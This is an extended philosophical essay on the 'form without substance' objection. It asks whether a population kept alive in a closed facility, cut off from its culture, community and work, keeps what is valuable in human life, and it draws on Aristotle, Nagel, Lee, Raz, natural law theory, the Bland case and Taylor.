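# Whether Keeping People Alive Without Their Culture, Community and Surroundings Preserves What Is Valuable in Human Life

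## What does the objection claim?

The "form without substance" objection in ethics is that people can go on living, in good health and with children to follow them, after losing the things that made their lives worth protecting. Suppose a government moves a community of ten thousand people into a closed facility for life. Staff feed them, house them and treat their illnesses. The residents may have children, who will also live there. But the facility has no assembly, court, market or newspaper, so nobody can take part in public life. Outside staff do all the necessary work. The rules forbid the community's festivals, apprenticeships and the teaching of its language, so the residents cannot pass on their customs. Supporters of the objection would say that even if a visiting doctor found nothing wrong, the government has preserved only the outward form of a human community.

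The label covers a family of arguments with no single author. "Form" here has its everyday meaning of how a thing looks from outside. (For Aristotle, the form of a thing is what makes it the thing it is, which is nearly the opposite.) Biological preservation means keeping human beings alive and able to reproduce, whatever happens to their way of life. The supporting conditions are the company, culture, work and physical surroundings that, on this view, a valuable human life needs.

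### The argument in steps

1. What is valuable in a human life consists in certain activities and relationships, such as friendship, useful work, worship and bringing up children in a way of life.
2. These activities and relationships cannot exist without the supporting conditions.
3. Biological preservation can succeed completely while the supporting conditions are missing.
4. Therefore biological preservation can succeed completely while what is valuable in human life is missing.

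If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument depends heavily on the phrase "consists in". A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having only for what it leads to, as money is, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. A constitutive part of a good helps make up that good instead of causing it. Two people playing together make up a duet, while the heating in the hall only helps them to play. If friendship merely caused something else with final value, such as a pleasant state of mind, the staff could produce the same state with films or a mild drug, and the residents would have lost only a means to it. But if friendship is itself part of a life's going well, films or a drug cannot replace it.

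Step 2 is a strong claim, and a defender has to argue for it one condition at a time, because some conditions will turn out to have substitutes. A fishing people's skills may depend on a particular river, for example, but friendship needs company and no particular landscape.

Step 3 is less simple for a whole community than for one prisoner, even though it looks like the safest premise. Infants need adults to raise them and talk to them, so unless staff take every child away at birth, a population that reproduces will keep families, some shared speech and some affection. The facility can abolish public life much more easily than company. Real cases are therefore likely to involve partial loss, and the argument must work for those cases to be of much use.

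The conclusion is only that survival is not enough to preserve what is valuable in human life. Survival is still necessary, because people must be alive to take part in a culture or community, and none of the four steps implies that the residents would be better off dead.

### Three readings

How much value goes missing is a separate matter, on which supporters of the objection can disagree.

On the strong reading, survival without the supporting conditions has no value. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution, made a similar claim about the country's village communities in a speech excerpted in The Fight to Spread Life's *Mere Survival is A Lot*. He granted that the villages might have lasted, but said that "mere survival has no value" and that what counted was the plane on which they had survived. Ambedkar was judging an institution he thought narrow and ignorant, and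 the claim is fairly easy to accept for institutions. It is much harder to defend for persons, because it is false if anything of final value remains in the facility, whether a joke between neighbours, pleasure in a meal, or simply being alive. The strong reading puts the value of bare survival at zero, not below it, so it does not imply that such a life is worse for the person than no life, as a life of permanent agony may be.

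On the moderate reading, such survival has some value but does not preserve what made human life worth preserving. This is easier to believe, but it risks being trivial, since almost everyone will agree that life in the facility is worse than life outside. A defender must also claim that the remaining goods differ in kind from the lost ones, or are so slight by comparison that "preserved" is the wrong word. Similarly, a museum that rescues only the frame from a fire has saved something of value but has not preserved the painting.

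On the conditional reading, the value of survival depends on whether the supporting conditions can return. Suppose that the doors will open in twenty years and that some residents will still remember the language and the crafts. Survival then preserves the people and their knowledge until they can use it. The defender has to show that a return is possible after that long, which is a question of fact, and explain why the prospect of return should give worth to the years inside, which is a question of value. If waiting has only instrumental value, a resident who dies in the nineteenth year has gained nothing from it herself, although her children may gain a great deal.

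### People, cultures and humanity

"What is valuable in human life" could mean the well-being of the people now alive, the value of their culture, or the value of humanity's continued existence. The facility affects each of these differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is non-instrumentally good for a person. This differs from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer, for example, is good, but it is not good for the painting. A culture may also have value that is not value for someone. An epic, a system of navigation or a body of law might be worth keeping as an achievement, even if no living person were worse off for its loss. Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel made a related claim in a 1965 address quoted in The Fight to Spread Life. He thought Judaism was significant because it was a source of meaning for all peoples, not because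 it helped one particular people survive. A person can also want human beings to exist in a thousand years without having anyone's customs or happiness in mind.

In ordinary life, one of these values can be preserved while another is lost. The grandchildren of migrants may do well in a new language while the old one dies out. An archive may hold every song of a people whose last singer is dead. If the facility were the last settlement on Earth, it would secure the survival of the species but destroy the culture, and its residents might or might not live well.

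Philosophers who disagree about welfarism, the view that well-being is ultimately the only value, can also disagree about whether the loss of a culture matters in its own right. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that things are good or bad because of their contribution, "actual or possible, to human life and its quality". On his principle, the loss of a culture matters because of its effect on the people who lived by it or might have done so. A critic of welfarism can count the loss of the culture separately. Philosophers also disagree about whether a group has a well-being distinct from that of its members. In any case, someone who moves straight from "their culture is gone" to "their lives have lost their worth" has not explained what part the culture played in those lives.

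### Aristotle on living and living well

Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, contains one of the oldest versions of the contrast. Aristotle says that the Greek city, called the "state" in the English translation, begins "in the bare needs of life" and continues "for the sake of a good life". In his account, families form to meet daily wants and join into villages, and several villages make a city once they are nearly self-sufficient together.

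In the third book Aristotle tests the idea on imaginary cases similar to the facility. If Corinth and Megara were brought together until their walls touched, and their citizens intermarried, they would still not be one city. Ten thousand carpenters, farmers and shoemakers would not be a city either if they shared only exchange and an alliance against wrongdoers. He writes that a city cannot exist without a shared place, protection from crime and trade, but that these together do not constitute one. He looks for what is missing in family connections, brotherhoods, common sacrifices and amusements, all of which he credits to friendship. This is already the distinction between a condition and a constitutive part, applied to a community. It does not settle step 1, however, because Aristotle goes on to call the brotherhoods, sacrifices and amusements "means" towards the good life.

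Another of Aristotle's comparisons supplies an argument for the moderate reading, which had lacked one. He says that when a body dies, its hand is a hand only in the sense that a stone hand is, because things are defined by their function and power, and a thing that can no longer perform its function keeps only its name. Someone who accepts this can say that a community without public life, work or customs is a community in name only, without denying that its members have some good in their lives. The comparison is less convincing for individuals, though Aristotle does apply it to them when he says that a person who cannot live in society, or has no need to, is "either a beast or a god". The residents of the facility still reason, quarrel and grieve. A resident who left might also take up her trade within the month, whereas a dead hand will never work again.

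Aristotle himself does not go nearly as far as the strong reading. He allows that people also hold a community together for the sake of mere life, in which there may be "some noble element" as long as its evils do not greatly outweigh the good. He adds that people cling to life through great misfortune, "seeming to find in life a natural sweetness and happiness".

Aristotle argues that a city must aim at living well, not merely at living, because otherwise slaves and animals could form one, and they cannot, having no share in happiness or in a life of free choice. He believed that some people were slaves by nature, so for him the distinction between living and living well also divided one class of people from another. It made the slaves' exclusion seem to result from their own nature. A modern supporter of the objection can reject that premise and has good reason to, since a slave lacks a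 life of free choice because an owner has taken it away.

### Dubos and the zoo

The passage comparing people to zoo animals is usually attributed to René Dubos (1901–1982), a microbiologist who left laboratory work in the 1960s to write about the human environment. According to the passage, wild animals can survive and even multiply in city zoos, but they lose the physical and behavioural splendour they have in their natural habitat. Human beings can almost certainly survive and multiply in a polluted technological civilisation too, but "we may sacrifice much of our humanness in adapting to such conditions". On this view, the danger is that people will adapt successfully. They will get used to the dirt and noise of New York or Tokyo, and in doing so suppress needs that, according to the passage, date back to the Stone Age.

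The passage is only loosely attributed to René Dubos. The Fight to Spread Life reprints it and credits it to an unnamed microbiologist and environmentalist, and *René Dubos*, a collection of quotations, attributes a variant of the opening lines to him without giving a source. Dubos certainly had this concern. The publisher's summary of his *So Human an Animal* describes a danger that people will lose their "humanness" to mechanised surroundings.

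Dubos (1969) makes a narrower case in his lecture *The Diseases of Civilization*. He observed that biologists call a species adapted when it is fit enough for its environment to multiply and spread. By that test, human beings are "remarkably adapted" to industrial cities. He rejected the test for humans, partly because further population growth had itself become objectionable. He also found fault with the physiologists' test, by which a response is adaptive if it keeps the body in balance. Scar tissue heals a wound, but in the liver it means cirrhosis. Northern Europeans had learned to live almost cheerfully with smog while chronic lung disease became the region's largest medical problem. The lecture gives good support to the idea that population growth and apparent contentment can hide damage. But the damage it describes is to health, and the facility's residents are healthy, so it cannot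 support the claim about lost humanness.

Some of what Dubos reported is even evidence against that claim. He noted that Hong Kong and Holland were among the most crowded places in the world, yet their people were in good physical and mental health, because over centuries they had developed manners that limited conflict and left individuals much freedom. Country people suffered terribly in the new industrial towns, but within a few decades they almost liked the crowds. This kind of adaptation looks more like making a new human way of life than losing one. The residents of the facility are in a worse position because the rules prevent them from making a new way of life.

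Zoologists have also disputed the picture of the zoo. According to Time magazine, H. Hediger, director of the zoo at Basel, held that animals in the wild are not really free, because they follow restricted routines "punctuated by terror" and each is tied to a territory or a rank. He thought that zoo animals, if properly housed, fed and entertained, often lead happier lives than their visitors. By including entertainment, Hediger concedes that food and shelter are not enough, but he and Dubos disagree about whether keepers can supply the rest.

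Another problem is that "splendour", like the serenity of the Vermeer, may not be good for whatever has it, even if a wolf running down a deer is splendid to watch. The passage moves from what is admirable in an animal to what the animal loses by captivity, without justifying the step. We need a view about what is good for the residents of the facility to know whether they are badly off, and not just sad to see.

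### What theories of well-being imply for the facility

Philosophers usually sort such views into three groups.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They must reject step 1 as it stands, because they think friendship and work matter only as sources of pleasure, and that the facility is bad only to the extent that its residents feel bad. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul that must choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and an oyster's faintly pleasant life, which can last as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Enough extra years of quiet comfort would likewise make the facility preferable to freedom. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by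 also ranking pleasures by quality, relying on the judgment of people who have experienced both kinds, who in the facility would be only the first generation.

The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. For the rest of her life, the machine would give a person the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and she would not know that she was on it. Nozick thought it a mistake to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not only to have the experience of doing them. If he is right, the residents would lack something even if the staff gave them convincing imitations of work and politics. Hedonists can answer that people get the most pleasure when they pursue other things for their own sake, so people benefit from believing that those things are valuable in themselves, whether or not they are. The encyclopedia's entry leaves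 the dispute open and warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the example. But the hedonist's answer raises a problem for the facility, because residents with nothing to do that they believed worth doing would have lost the way that, on this account, people get the most pleasure.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Adults whom the government brought in from outside want to go home, to be of use, and to teach their children the old songs. The facility frustrates these desires, even if their days there are pleasant. Those born inside are a harder case for the theory because they resemble the orphan monk discussed by philosophers, who entered a monastery as a small child and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. The problem is worse if well-being is simply the sum of satisfied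 desires. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. A facility could similarly raise its residents' score by giving them wants that are easy to meet.

Desire theorists often respond by counting what people would want if they knew all the facts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they must still require the person to actually have the desire. If people born inside would want public life once informed, but do not want it now, giving it to them satisfies none of their desires. Someone who insists that it would benefit them anyway has moved to the third group.

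Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or accomplishment, are good for people even apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka say these things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Step 1 fits most naturally with objective list theories, whose proponents can say that contented residents are missing something important. Critics call this judgment élitist. One response is a hybrid theory, on which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. On this theory, a contented resident with no accomplishments has gained little, but forcing accomplishments on her would not help.

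Objective list theories include several goods, which counts against the strong reading. The residents can still have friends, love their children and learn astronomy from books. They have little accomplishment, and even less autonomy if the list includes it, but they still have some of the goods on the list. Hedonists will also find some value in the life of a resident who enjoys her breakfast, as will desire theorists in the life of one who gets the window seat she wanted. A defender of the strong reading would have to describe a place with far fewer of these goods. Even then, some objective list theorists would count life itself as a good, and so would find some value in the life of any living resident.

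## Is it good merely to be alive?

The strong reading is true only if being alive has no value in itself, since every resident of the facility is alive. The moderate reading could be true even if being alive has some value, as long as that value is small compared with what the residents have lost.

### Nagel's two claims

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that dying is bad for a person only because it takes away what is good in life. He wrote that some of these goods, such as perception, desire, activity and thought, are so general that they make up human life. Many people regard these as great benefits, although they make misery possible as well as happiness.

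When Nagel reprinted the essay in his 1979 book *Mortal Questions*, he added a stronger claim. Philosophers sometimes misdate this claim to 1970, when the original version appeared. According to Nagel, if we set aside everything in a person's experience that makes her life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive" rather than neutral, because experience itself is good. On this view, a life can be worth living even when its bad experiences outweigh its good ones.

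Both versions set a limit on this. Nagel says that the value of life does not attach to "mere organic survival", and he asks readers to compare dying now with falling into a coma now and dying twenty years later without waking. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent, other things being equal, since the patient gains nothing from the extra twenty years.

Nagel imagines someone who is frozen for three hundred years and then woken, and who would experience the interval only as a sharp break. In the 1979 version, he says that her family and friends may have died, the language may have changed, and nothing in the society, landscape or culture would be familiar. He calls these inconveniences and says they would not cancel the basic advantage of continuing to exist.

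This comes close to directly denying the objection, since the sleeper has lost her company, her culture and her surroundings. But she wakes among people whose language she can learn and finds work she can take up, while the facility's rules deny its residents most of that. The example shows at most that a person can lose her own supporting conditions and still have a good life when other such conditions are open to her. It also does little to support the conditional reading, because freezing uses up none of the sleeper's conscious years, whereas residents who wait twenty years for the doors to open use up twenty of theirs.

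Nagel thinks a person can be contented and still have suffered a loss. In his example, a brain injury leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a happy infant, and a custodian satisfies all the wants he still has. Nagel regards this as a severe misfortune for the man himself, because we should compare his condition with what he was and what he could have been. A supporter of the moderate reading can likewise say that contented residents have suffered a loss. But the size of a loss is a separate question from the value of what remains, and Nagel's claim about experience is about what remains.

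### Kagan's sum

Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, put the question as a sum in his 2012 book *Death*, in passages quoted by Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*. Add up the contents of a life, meaning whatever the correct theory of well-being counts as good or bad for the person, to get a "content subtotal". If being alive is itself good, add some extra points for that. In the simplest version the extra is a fixed amount for each year:

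value of a life = value of its contents + (value of one year alive × number of years)

Suppose someone has twenty years left to live, and the contents of each year are worth −1. If being alive adds nothing, those years are worth −20, and she would be better off without them. If being alive adds 2 a year, they are worth −20 + 40, or +20, and she has reason to want them. Her pains and pleasures are the same in both cases, so whether her life is worth continuing depends on how much value being alive has in itself.

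Nagel's coma example shows that the sum is ambiguous, because the extra points could be for each year alive or for each year of consciousness. The two readings give different totals only when someone is alive but not conscious, as with a patient who will never wake.

| | Being alive adds nothing | Each year alive adds 2 | Each conscious year adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty waking years, contents −1 a year | −20 | +20 | +20 |
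| Twenty years in a coma, no contents | 0 | +40 | 0 |

If each year alive adds 2 points, the coma is better than the waking life and 40 points better than immediate death. Anyone who, like Nagel, is indifferent between the coma and immediate death has to reject that. But the coma scores zero whether being alive adds nothing or adds value only in conscious years, so the example can't show which of these views is right. The difference matters for the residents because they are conscious, so their years alive would count on the second view.

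The claim that consciousness adds something rests mostly on the judgment that a rather bad life can still be worth having, and on the fact that people hold on to such lives, which Aristotle attributed to a natural sweetness in living. That people hold on is weak evidence, because natural selection would give animals a powerful drive to stay alive whether or not their lives were good for them.

### Lee's argument that life is neutral

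Andrew Lee, a philosopher at the University of Oslo when he wrote the paper, argues that life itself adds no extra value. He supports this by asking how the value of life itself could depend on how long the life lasts, and showing that each answer has a consequence hardly anyone would accept.

If every year of being alive adds the same amount of value, the total grows without limit. Lee imagines a person who lives for ever but experiences only a neutral grey, with no pleasure, pain, desire, knowledge or friendship. If there is any such yearly value, however small, this life is better than an excellent life of normal length, and even than one that lasts almost a quadrillion years. Lee's case is worse than the oyster's life that troubles hedonists, because the oyster has some faint pleasure. The argument applies particularly to Nagel, who says that more life is better than less, and that Bach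 had more of this good than Schubert simply because he lived longer.

Perhaps, then, being alive adds the same amount of value to every life, whether long or short. To make a 73-year life worth living when its contents are bad on the whole, that amount would have to outweigh 73 years of accumulated badness. (Lee takes the 73 years from a United Nations estimate of life expectancy at birth.) He then imagines a one-minute life that contains all that badness, which makes the minute more than 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the longer life. Being alive still adds the full amount of value, so the theory implies that the one-minute life is worth living.

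A compromise looks more promising. The value of life itself might rise with length but level off towards a ceiling, which Lee writes as

value of life itself = *c* × *t* / (*t* + *n*)

where *t* is the length of the life in years, *c* is the ceiling, and *n* is the length of life that earns half of the ceiling. A very large *n* gives almost a straight line and brings back the eternal grey life. A very small *n* gives almost the same amount to everyone and brings back the minute of hell.

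Lee also tests a middle value, *n* = 73. To illustrate his algebra, suppose the ceiling is 146 points, so that a life of 73 years gets 73 points for being alive. A bad life of that length is then just worth living if its contents score slightly above −73, or about −1 a year. A good life of the same length, with contents scoring slightly below +73, totals just under 146, so the eternal grey life, at 146, is slightly better. A life of one year gets 146/74, or just under 2 points, for being alive, so it is worth living even if it is nearly twice as bad as an average year of the bad life.

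Lee thinks almost everyone will reject these results, but they are less damaging than the earlier ones. The "good life" in the comparison is only mildly good if the bad life was only mildly bad. An excellent life, with contents worth +3 a year, would score 292, far more than the grey one. And someone who already accepts 73 years at −1 may not be shocked by one year at nearly −2. Lee's example of a 100,000-year life, with contents slightly better than −1 a year, is more awkward for the compromise. This life is longer than the original bad life and better in an average year, yet the formula implies that it is not worth living, because the bonus levels off while the badness keeps accumulating.

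Lee considers several other replies to his argument. If the value of being alive grew with the variety of a person's experiences, then a life made up entirely of pain, hunger, nausea, anxiety and itching could be worth living as long as each was mild enough. If it grew only with the goods in the life, this would give the right answer in all the troublesome cases, but the value would then seem to come from the goods rather than from being alive. Someone might instead say that the value of being alive cannot be compared with the value of a life's contents. That blocks Lee's argument, but it also gives up Nagel's claim that being alive can make up for bad contents.

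Some philosophers accept that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. If being alive were good in itself, the larger population could be better even if the lives in it otherwise contained more bad than good. A government that reasoned this way could justify replacing a thriving town with a great many crowded facilities full of unhappy people.

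Lee concedes that his results are less troubling if life itself adds only a very small amount of value, but argues that the view then loses its interest. Even that small amount would make the strong reading false, though it would matter little to the moderate one.

Part of the disagreement with Nagel may also be about whether his general goods count among the contents of a life. Lee suggests that when people judge a bad life to be worth living, its contents may not be bad on the whole, and people may have measured them wrongly. They could have left out Nagel's general goods. The grey life has no desires, no knowledge and almost nothing to perceive or do, so it lacks nearly everything that Nagel listed in 1970. One can agree with Lee that such a life is worth nothing and also agree with the earlier Nagel that perceiving, wanting, acting and thinking, which the residents of the facility do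 every day, are great goods.

### Raz on life as a precondition

Joseph Raz (2001), in *The value of staying alive*, argues that life is a precondition of good and normally a conditional good, but not good in itself and unconditionally. For Raz, the content of a person's life, meaning her activities, relationships and experiences, is what makes it good. Whether it is good for her to go on living depends on what that content would be, or perhaps on what she can reasonably expect it to be. A precondition of good things need not itself be good, since a person must be alive to suffer torture as well as to enjoy her daughter's wedding.

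Raz's thesis is close to step 1 of the objection, since on both views the value of a life lies in activities and relationships. It also fits the conditional reading, since a reasonable expectation that the doors will open would be relevant to whether a resident benefits from staying alive. But Raz also includes experiences, and his thesis doesn't imply that they lose their value when a person's customs or surroundings change. Noonan (2013) gives a similar account in *The Life-Value of Death*, in reply to Nagel. He attributes the good of living to experiences, activities, institutions and resources, and he counts the enjoyment of experiencing the world as valuable in itself, along with forming relationships and acting creatively.

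Critics have questioned how Raz connects a life's value with what the person chooses and pursues. In a 2012 lecture, he discussed people in constant, severe pain. One chooses to die and another chooses to live, and Raz could not see that either was making a mistake. Edward (2022), in *Euthanasia and well-being*, takes him to have concluded that choosing to live makes such a life worth living. Edward objects that this conflicts with Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom*, where he says that people pursue a goal because they believe it has value apart from their choosing it. If so, the goal behind the choice to live must already have value, and the choice cannot create it. Edward admits that Raz's wording is hard to interpret, but notes that one goal Raz mentions is simply experiencing the world. If that goal is worth having before anyone chooses it, Raz has moved some way towards Nagel.

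A reviewer of Raz's later book *The Roots of Normativity*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attacked his conclusion that people have no reason, simply as such, to improve the conditions of their lives. The reviewer imagines two men, Roger and Wilco, who fail in everything they set out to do. Roger can tell his troubles to a barkeeper, who is not really a friend, and this brings him comfort and peace. Wilco has nobody to confide in and is miserable. The reviewer says that Roger is surely better off. The example does not refute the thesis about staying alive, because comfort is part of the content of Roger's life, but it does count against the strong reading. A resident whose projects have all failed may still have someone to talk to in the evening, and she is better off than she would be without that company.

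### Life as a basic good

The natural law theorists John Finnis, Germain Grisez and David Oderberg hold that life has value apart from what it contains. They base ethics on a short list of basic goods, each of which gives people a reason to act that needs no further reason. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. On this view, a patient in a permanent coma has lost the ability to share in the other goods but still has the good of life.

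Their best argument starts from the claim that a human person is a living human organism, not a mind that occupies one. For an organism, to exist is to be alive, so life cannot be a tool that the person uses. If her bodily life were good only for the conscious states it allowed, her body would be equipment belonging to a separate mind. Since they hold that there is no such separate mind, they conclude that the good of the living body is the person's own good, and that it lasts as long as she is alive, awake or not.

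Jeff McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, rejects the first step. He believes that a person is not identical with her organism and ceases to exist when she irreversibly loses consciousness, even if the organism lives on. If he is right, we cannot use the coma to judge what survival is worth to the person, because she has not survived. This would also explain Nagel's indifference, since both of his options end the person's existence today.

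If a person is an organism, the patient in the bed is still the same woman. It does not follow that being alive in that state is good for her, because a thing can exist in a state that is neither good nor bad for it. A natural law theorist can reply that living things do well when their vital functions work, as an oak does when it grows and heals, and that the patient's body still digests food, fights infection and repairs its wounds. The dispute then depends on whether what is good for an oak is the same kind of thing as what is good for a person. On most theories of well-being, it is not. Perfectionists, who explain what is good for a person in terms of her nature, are the most likely to disagree.

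Lee's cases do not settle this dispute. Finnis and Grisez hold that basic goods have no common measure, so they would not add points for being alive and subtract points for pain. They also do not need to claim that being alive can make up for a life's bad contents. Their main practical conclusion is that nobody should choose to destroy a basic good, which still allows patients to refuse treatment that is futile or too burdensome.

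### The Bland case

In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), English judges considered the case of a man who was alive but had no awareness. Anthony Bland, a young football supporter, had his lungs crushed in the Hillsborough stadium disaster of April 1989, and the loss of oxygen destroyed the parts of his brain needed for consciousness. His brain stem still worked, so he breathed unaided and his eyes opened, but he was in a persistent vegetative state with no prospect of recovery. Nurses fed him through a tube. With his parents' support, the hospital trust asked the courts to declare that his doctors could lawfully stop the treatment and feeding that kept him alive.

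The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously agreed in February 1993, and Bland died the following month. Lord Goff said the question was whether it was in Bland's best interests to have his life prolonged by this treatment, not whether it was in his best interests to die. Since the treatment could do nothing for him, the doctors had no duty to continue it. The judges counted tube feeding as part of his medical care and treated withdrawing it as an omission rather than an act of killing, though a lethal injection would still have been murder.

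Some of the judges came close to Nagel's view. Lord Keith thought it must make no difference to someone with no awareness, and no hope of regaining it, whether he lives or dies. Lord Mustill concluded that Bland had no best interests of any kind. Finnis criticised the decision in the *Law Quarterly Review* that year. He thought it was a mistake to think that Bland had gone and left only a body behind, because the living body was Bland himself.

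The case is limited evidence about the value of life. The judges decided what doctors must do, and a doctor might have no duty to provide a treatment even if it did the patient some slight good. But they refused to treat merely keeping the body alive as a benefit that doctors must always secure. Their reasons depended throughout on Bland's permanent lack of awareness, so the decision does not support the same conclusion about people who are awake and unhappy.

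### Respect for people

If a patient has no interest in living, why should a lethal injection be murder? Lord Browne-Wilkinson, another of the judges, admitted that he found it hard to give a moral answer. Raz offers part of one. Having argued that continued life is not unconditionally good for the person who has it, Raz (2001), in *Respecting people*, concludes that the duty to respect other people's lives must rest on something else. He also points out that the value of what a person's life contains can change without changing other people's duty not to kill her, so murder is no less wrong if the victim was having a bad year. Raz says that we have a duty to respect people rather than their lives.

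J. David Velleman argues similarly in several essays, including *Beyond Price*, that weighing benefits against burdens is an inadequate way to decide about death, because the value of the person is also at stake. On his view, how much a person matters does not depend on how good her life is for her.

Given this distinction, Raz's view does not imply that the government may stop feeding the residents, even if the strong reading is true and life in the facility has little or no value. Respect for people may also provide a more direct reason to condemn the facility than adding up what the residents' lives contain. A government that locks up ten thousand people for life and forbids them to teach their language has wronged them, whatever their level of well-being. But that wrong concerns how the government treats them, and it does not show that their survival is worth nothing.

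### From the coma to the facility

The coma is the most convincing case of survival without value. The patient's body is alive, but the things that made her life good are gone. Supporters of the objection say the same about the residents of the facility.

But the coma example works because without consciousness the patient loses everything at once. She has no pleasure, friendship, thought or work, and satisfies no desire that she could know about. Hedonists, desire theorists and most objective list theorists can therefore agree that the twenty years do not benefit her. The residents, by contrast, are conscious. They taste their food, miss their homes, argue with their neighbours and worry about their children. If Nagel is right about experience, each conscious year has some value apart from any pleasures in it. If Lee and Raz are right, the value of those years depends entirely on what they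 contain, which is much more than the grey in Lee's example.

So denying that life itself is good does little to support the strong reading. Its defender must still show that losing company, culture, work and familiar surroundings can leave a conscious life as empty as the coma. A defender of the moderate reading has less to show, but must still give a reason to think that these conditions supported the most important part of what a conscious person has to lose. Nagel's example cannot provide that reason, because the patient never wakes up and so cannot miss anything.

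## Is the company of others part of a good life or a means to it?

Suppose the facility opens a wing of single apartments, and the residents who move there never see a friend or relative again. Instead, an actor visits each of them every afternoon. He remembers one resident's birthday, laughs at her jokes and asks about her bad knee. She believes he is fond of her, but he is bored and glad when his shift ends. His visits still do as much for her mood, sleep and blood pressure as a friend's would. She has therefore lost nothing if company is valuable only for its effects, but if friendship is itself part of a good life, she has lost part of hers, however well he acts.

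How much a keeper could replace depends on whether company is part of a good life or a means to it. If it is a means, the keeper has to find out what company does for people and produce the same effects some other way. If it is part of a good life, only other people can provide it, and their companionship has to be sincere.

Company could also be both part of a good life and a means to it. Noonan thinks that forming relationships is good in itself, but also counts caring relationships among the things people need as a means, because they nurture emotional life. So evidence that company is good for the heart cannot show that it is only a means. Whether lonely people die sooner is a separate question, which an argument that friendship is part of a good life cannot settle.

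### Why Aristotle's happy person needs friends

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "without friends no one would choose to live, though he had all other goods." By itself, this remark describes what people would choose, and a hedonist can easily explain that choice, since most people expect to be miserable on their own.

In Book 9 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle argues that even a supremely happy person, who already has every good thing, needs friends. He grants that such a person does not need merely useful friends, who could supply nothing that person lacks, and he more or less grants the same about friends kept for amusement. If company were only a means, the happiest life could therefore be a solitary one. Aristotle finds this absurd. He says nobody would choose the whole world on condition of being alone, because it is human nature to live with others.

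Some of the reasons he adds are about what friends do for a person. People stay active more easily in company than alone, they can observe their neighbours' actions better than their own, and good company trains them in virtue. A keeper might find other ways to provide each of these benefits.

Aristotle's last reason starts from the claim that human life in the full sense consists in perceiving and understanding. A good person takes pleasure in being aware of her own life. Because a friend is "another self", the friend's existence is worth having for her in almost the same way as her own, so she needs to be aware of it too. She can do this only by living together with the friend. Aristotle says that for human beings this means sharing in discussion and thought, not just "feeding in the same place" as cattle do.

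The actor in the single apartments shares discussion but not thought, since he hides most of what he thinks. Aristotle's argument explains what the actor's visits lack. But it depends on the idea that a friend is another self, which Aristotle asserts more than he defends, and it strictly applies only to good people who have good friends. It explains little of the value of workmates and neighbours, who make up most of the company that most people have.

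### Goods that people can only have together

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's argument covers more of ordinary company. In his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", he asks whether every good is ultimately a good for separate individuals. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, explains irreducibly social goods by contrasting them with national defence. An army cannot protect one citizen and leave her neighbours exposed, so people must provide defence collectively. Yet each citizen's safety is a good for her alone, and the army's value is the sum of these separate benefits. Taylor thinks the value of language and culture cannot be divided in this way. A sentence has meaning only within a whole language, which no single speaker made, and actions such as promising or apologising similarly depend on shared practices.

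In another essay, Taylor gives the everyday example of someone remarking to her neighbour over the fence that the weather is fine. Both already knew this, so the remark gives no information, but they now attend to the weather together, where before each had noticed it separately. Taylor distinguishes things that are good for me and for you from things that are good for us. Friendship seems to consist largely of the second kind, and more sunshine would not compensate either neighbour for losing the other.

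The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objected that a thing has value only if it is valuable to someone, and that each person enjoys her goods alone, however sociable she is. Keba thinks this doesn't refute Taylor, who agrees that goods benefit individuals but claims that we cannot understand some of these benefits by studying the individuals in isolation. Each player in a duet, for example, has her own enjoyment of it, which she could not have had by herself.

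Keba also makes a more damaging objection of his own, to Taylor's further argument that culture is good because nobody could think, choose or act without it. Keba replies that culture itself depends on facts of nature, and that it is arbitrary to stop at culture when listing what human action needs. By the same reasoning, oxygen would be as much a good as culture. Like Raz's distinction between a good and its precondition in the case of life, this counts against any argument that something is good in itself because people need it. But it does not affect the example of the fence, because friendship consists in talk, trust and shared attention rather than depending on them as preconditions.

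Taylor also gives a reason to doubt that a substitute could provide what company does. Rothfork, in the university course notes *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, highlights a passage where Taylor calls it a confusion to treat a culture as a mere instrument. The instrumental view assumes that we could identify the result separately and then look for another way to get it. But people who take up music or physics learn what it is worth only through years of practice with others, which also change them. Looking for a substitute makes sense for results of company that can be specified in advance, such as lower blood pressure, but much less sense for what two sisters have after forty years of talking to each other.

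### Company as something people are owed

If company is so important, a society may owe it to its members. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten central capabilities, or things that people must actually be able to do or be: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and thought, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. Affiliation covers being able to live with other people and show concern for them, and having "the social bases of self-respect and nonhumiliation".

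Nussbaum derives the list from the idea of human dignity and of a life in which "truly human functioning", a phrase she takes from Marx, is possible. A society that leaves people below the threshold for any capability is not fully just, however rich it is, and providing more of one capability does not excuse neglecting another. This is hard to reconcile with the view that company is only a means to health. If it were, a government that kept isolated people healthy would have no further duty to address their isolation.

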